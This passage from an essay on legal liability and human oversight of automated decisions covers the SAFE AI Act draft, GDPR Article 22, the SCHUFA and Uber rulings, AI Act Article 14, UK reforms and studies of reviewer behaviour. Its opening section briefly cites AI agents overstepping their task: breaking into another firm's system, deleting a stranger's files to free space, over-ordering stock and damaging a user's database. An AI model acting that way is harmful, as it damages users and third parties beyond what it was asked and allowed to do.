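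The second is the SAFE AI Act, from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy. In November, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the outline, emphasising civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. By early December the sponsors had a discussion draft. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

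This looks close to strict liability, because the description doesn't mention the developer's carelessness as a condition. It would suit a case where an agent breaks into another company's system while doing an innocent task. But "unintended" could be hard to apply. If a user asks an agent to free up disk space and it deletes a stranger's files to do so, the user intended to free up the space but not to delete those files, and the developer intended neither. The final text would have to specify whose intention counts.

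The draft would also leave some losses with the people who bear them now. The shop that received 1,000 units is the agent's user, so it probably couldn't claim as a third party, and neither could Lemkin for his own database. Congress hasn't passed the bill, and Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. The bill wouldn't override stronger state laws, so California's ban on blaming the AI could remain in force.

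## European rules on decisions made solely by machine

Under American contract law, two programs can make a binding deal that nobody has reviewed. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter about important decisions that affect a person, such as refusing them a loan or ending their work. Since May 2018, Article 22 has restricted these decisions when a machine makes them alone. Courts have therefore had to decide how much a human must do before a decision no longer counts as made solely by machine.

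### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court treated this right as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break the rule even if nobody complains.

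The three exceptions are solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to give their point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. They can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Article 22 therefore provides for both required and backup humans. Under the general rule, a human is required because the decision would be unlawful without one, even if the software could send out refusals by itself. Under the exceptions, the human is a backup who steps in only if the person affected asks, and otherwise the automated decision stands.

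### When a credit score is the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA case, after a German company that supplies credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

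If that argument had succeeded, nobody would have owed OQ a full explanation. SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked, wouldn't have counted as making the decision, and the lender generally wouldn't have known enough to explain the score. The CJEU prevented this by treating the score as a decision whenever a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused loans "in almost all cases" when a consumer's score was too low.

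The court applied the word "solely" to the calculation of the score, which was plainly automatic, without examining what the bank's employees did with each application. It used the bank's reliance on the score to establish that the score affected people significantly. Having a clerk who always follows the score therefore doesn't take it outside Article 22.

The court's approach is a good way to deal with people who review in name only, because it depends on what happens to applicants rather than on anyone's job title. But the court didn't specify how much reliance is too much, and a refusal rate can be misleading, because if low scores were very accurate, a careful clerk would also refuse almost everyone who had one. Anthropic's 97% approval rate for coding prompts was ambiguous for the same reason.

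The ruling didn't make credit scoring unlawful, but scores that fall under Article 22 must qualify for one of its exceptions. A German statute on scoring might provide one, though the German court seriously doubted that the statute was compatible with EU law.

### Uber's reviewers in Krakow

Earlier that year, an appeal court in Amsterdam had to decide whether Uber's human review of suspected fraud was enough. Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers wanted to know why. Uber replied that its software only detected possible fraud, which a specialised team then investigated. Two members of the team had to agree before Uber closed an account. A lower court had accepted this as meaningful human intervention, as the law firm De Clercq explains in *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

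On 4 April 2023 the appeal court disagreed. It found that the human role was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to the trade news site TaxiPoint. The reviewers worked remotely from Krakow, Poland, and the drivers had no chance to speak to them. Uber also hadn't made clear what qualifications the reviewers had. The lower court had relied on Uber's description of the procedure, but the appeal court wanted evidence that the reviewers could change the result.

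According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, three of the four drivers won a right to information about the decisions, which they could use in a challenge. The court issued two other rulings that day, on requests for data from Uber and from Ola, another ride-hailing company. Ola's drivers had asked about its "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and how it allocated rides. Metikoš (2023) notes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the court largely granted the requests in all three cases.

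Uber then failed to explain two of the deactivations properly. In October 2023 a court found that it owed €584,000 in penalties, according to WageIndicator's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* (2023). The penalty was €4,000 a day, which works out to 146 days of non-compliance.

### The incentive to add a nominal reviewer

On a literal reading of "solely", any human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. Suppose a lender's software refuses 10,000 applications a year. An employee would need about 28 hours to spend ten seconds on each, or about 1,670 hours to spend ten minutes on each. If ten seconds counts as human involvement, the lender can avoid the rule by paying one employee for less than a week's work.

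Regulators have tried to remove this incentive by requiring more than a signature. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) quotes guidance from European data protection authorities that oversight must not be "just a token gesture". Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defined "meaningful" precisely, but they mostly called for reviewers to understand the system, weigh all the relevant information and have the authority to disagree.

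The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, gives examples of reviewers who lacked these things (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). In Poland, advisers at job centres could officially override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, but they had excessive workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were responsible for checking automated demands for the repayment of benefits, but their targets rewarded them for issuing more demands.

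A regulator can check some of this from records of how long reviewers spend on each case, which documents they open, how often they override the system and what happens to those who do. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS suggests an organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

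In most cases, Article 14 requires only that the system allow for a backup human, not that anyone approve its decisions. A hiring system could reject applicants automatically and still comply if someone could override it, although Article 22 of the GDPR might then prohibit the rejections.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as software that looks for wanted people in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. Green describes this as the first known case of its kind in the United States.

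The word "separately" is important because a second reviewer who simply follows the first won't catch any more false matches. Uber's procedure also required two people to agree, and the appeal court still considered it symbolic. A large exception allows EU or national law to remove the check for police, border, migration and asylum work on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

Article 14 also obliges providers to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this is the only psychological bias the Act names, even though overseers probably have others. Awareness is a weak remedy, since a reviewer who knows about the bias may still lack the time or evidence to disagree.

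None of this is binding yet. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and law enforcement were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is August 2028.

### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

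The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. The change took effect on 5 February 2026, and Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* calls it part of the biggest divergence from the EU's GDPR since Brexit.

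The new definition makes it harder for companies to use a nominal reviewer, but they also have less reason to use one, because the new law removes the general prohibition on decisions made solely by machine. The prohibition remains for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information on health or ethnicity. A British lender can normally let software refuse a loan if the lender tells applicants about the decision, lets them challenge it and has a person intervene on request.

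| Rule | What the human must do | If the human does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, general rule | Take a real part in the decision | Any decision is unlawful |
| GDPR Article 22, exceptions | Review the decision on request | The decision stands, but ignoring a request is unlawful |
| AI Act Article 14, most high-risk systems | Be able to override or stop the system | The system may carry on |
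| AI Act Article 14, remote biometric identification | Confirm the match, with a second person | Nobody may act on the match |
| UK law, most decisions | Review the decision on request | The decision stands, but ignoring a request is unlawful |

### Do reviewers correct the machine?

Green also reviewed the evidence on whether people can do what these policies require, and concluded that the vast majority suggests they can't. Some reviewers trust the machine too much. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. The EDPS cites a mammogram study in which 27 radiologists, at every level of experience, became significantly less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

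Other reviewers make decisions worse by overriding the machine. American judges frequently detained defendants whom a risk assessment had recommended for release, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same score. Green mentions one better result from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

An experiment by the European Commission's research centre found both problems together. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Participants chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well in an earlier task. One group had no AI, a second had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality,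 and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. They followed neither closely, choosing the applicant with a clearly better grade only about 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The advice still changed the overall result. Participants without AI slightly favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI did not reduce bias about nationality.

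*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* describes this as aversion to algorithms, not automation bias. The AI Act's warning about automation bias would therefore not have addressed the main problem. In follow-up interviews, participants said they represented their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Letting reviewers override a system may achieve little if they think their employer would prefer them not to.

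The experiment was artificial, with small payments and applicants who had only done sums or played a money game. Reviewers may also rely on AI much more in other settings. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a study in which people chose equally between groups when they had no AI advice, but chose the candidates favoured by a racially biased AI up to 90% of the time when they had its advice.

The best evidence for human review comes from real recruitment in Denmark. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies at the job portal Jobindex, where recruiters could see an AI's list of candidates before searching for more themselves. The researchers divided women's chance of selection by men's, so 1 means equal treatment.

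| How Jobindex selected candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| AI's top candidates, with no human | 0.699 |
| Recruiter alone, ignoring the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Recruiter and AI together | 0.854 |
| – chosen from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| – found by the recruiter after seeing the list | 0.876 |

Recruiters chose when to use the list, so the vacancies in the second and third rows may differ. A fairer comparison uses only the 37,070 vacancies where they used it. The AI's top candidates alone would have scored 0.710 on those vacancies, compared with 0.854 after the recruiters' work. Both scores cover the same vacancies, so differences between vacancies can't explain the gap. The measure doesn't show whether the candidates were any good. One of the two researchers works for Jobindex.

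The recruiters' job was also very different from Uber's review or a permission prompt. They viewed about 106 CVs per vacancy on average, didn't see names or photographs, and could add people the AI had missed. Their own searches produced the most equal results, but a reviewer who can only accept or reject the machine's answer can't look for alternatives.

Explanations from the system are a less reliable aid to reviewers. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. This casts doubt on policies that rely on more information to make reviewers better.

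### The case for human review

Besides improving accuracy, a human reviewer can consider evidence from the person affected. OQ complained partly that SCHUFA held wrong data about her, which a more accurate scoring formula would not have corrected. She needed someone who could receive her evidence and act on it. The right to contest a decision gives people little protection if the only reply comes from the same software using the same data.

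A second argument is that dignity entitles someone who loses their income to an answer from a person who has considered their situation and can give reasons. Green cites research in which people found evaluation by an algorithm dehumanising, but Kaya and Bogers cite a study in which people thought AI hiring decisions were fairer than human ones. The dignity argument also doesn't justify using a reviewer who approves a refusal in ten seconds, because that person hasn't considered the applicant's situation.

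Human review also helps with cases the system wasn't built for. The EDPS gives the example of a benefits claimant whose income records conflict, or who has no document to prove hardship. A caseworker can phone the claimant, but a program designed for complete records can do little when they conflict or are missing. The program also often fails to detect that a case is unusual, so it may never refer it to the caseworker.

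These arguments favour spending more time on fewer cases. If 3% of the lender's 10,000 refused applicants object and each gets half an hour, the reviews take 150 hours, far less than giving everybody ten minutes. Green objects that this puts the burden on people already harmed, many of whom won't know that they can ask for a review or how to do it. A lender could partly address this by also reviewing a random sample of refusals, which would find errors among people who never complain.

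Green would go further and stop treating the individual reviewer as the main safeguard. Before a government agency adopted an algorithm, it would have to justify the choice in writing and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this material, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This process seems right for courts and welfare offices, where the person affected can't take their case elsewhere. The Danish study suggests that an organisation with good records can produce this kind of evidence.

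### Who is liable when the reviewer misses an error

Under the GDPR, liability falls mainly on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's data. A person harmed by a breach of the regulation can claim compensation from the controller, which must pay unless it proves it was in no way responsible. The EU's highest court held in 2024 that a company can't escape liability simply by blaming an employee who failed to follow instructions. Regulators can also fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching Article 22.

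The French data protection authority, CNIL, reports in *Automated decisions* that its Dutch counterpart fined Uber nearly €825 million. The Dutch authority found that Uber had deactivated drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings without human intervention. Both this fine and the earlier €584,000 penalty were imposed on the company, not its staff.

Missing an error does not in itself breach Article 22. Suppose a bank employee studies an application for ten minutes, misreads a payslip and agrees with the software's wrong refusal. Because the review was real, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not protect the applicant. She would have a stronger Article 22 claim if the employee had clicked "refuse" without looking. To win a claim over the misread payslip, she needs another legal basis, such as the GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate, or discrimination law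 if the error fits a pattern.

From December 2027, regulators will also be able to fine providers that build high-risk systems people can't properly oversee, and organisations that assign oversight to unsuitable people. The maximum fine will generally be €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But the AI Act gives victims no right to compensation. Automation bias is also hard to prove in a single case, because a reviewer who agreed with a wrong answer may have reached it independently.
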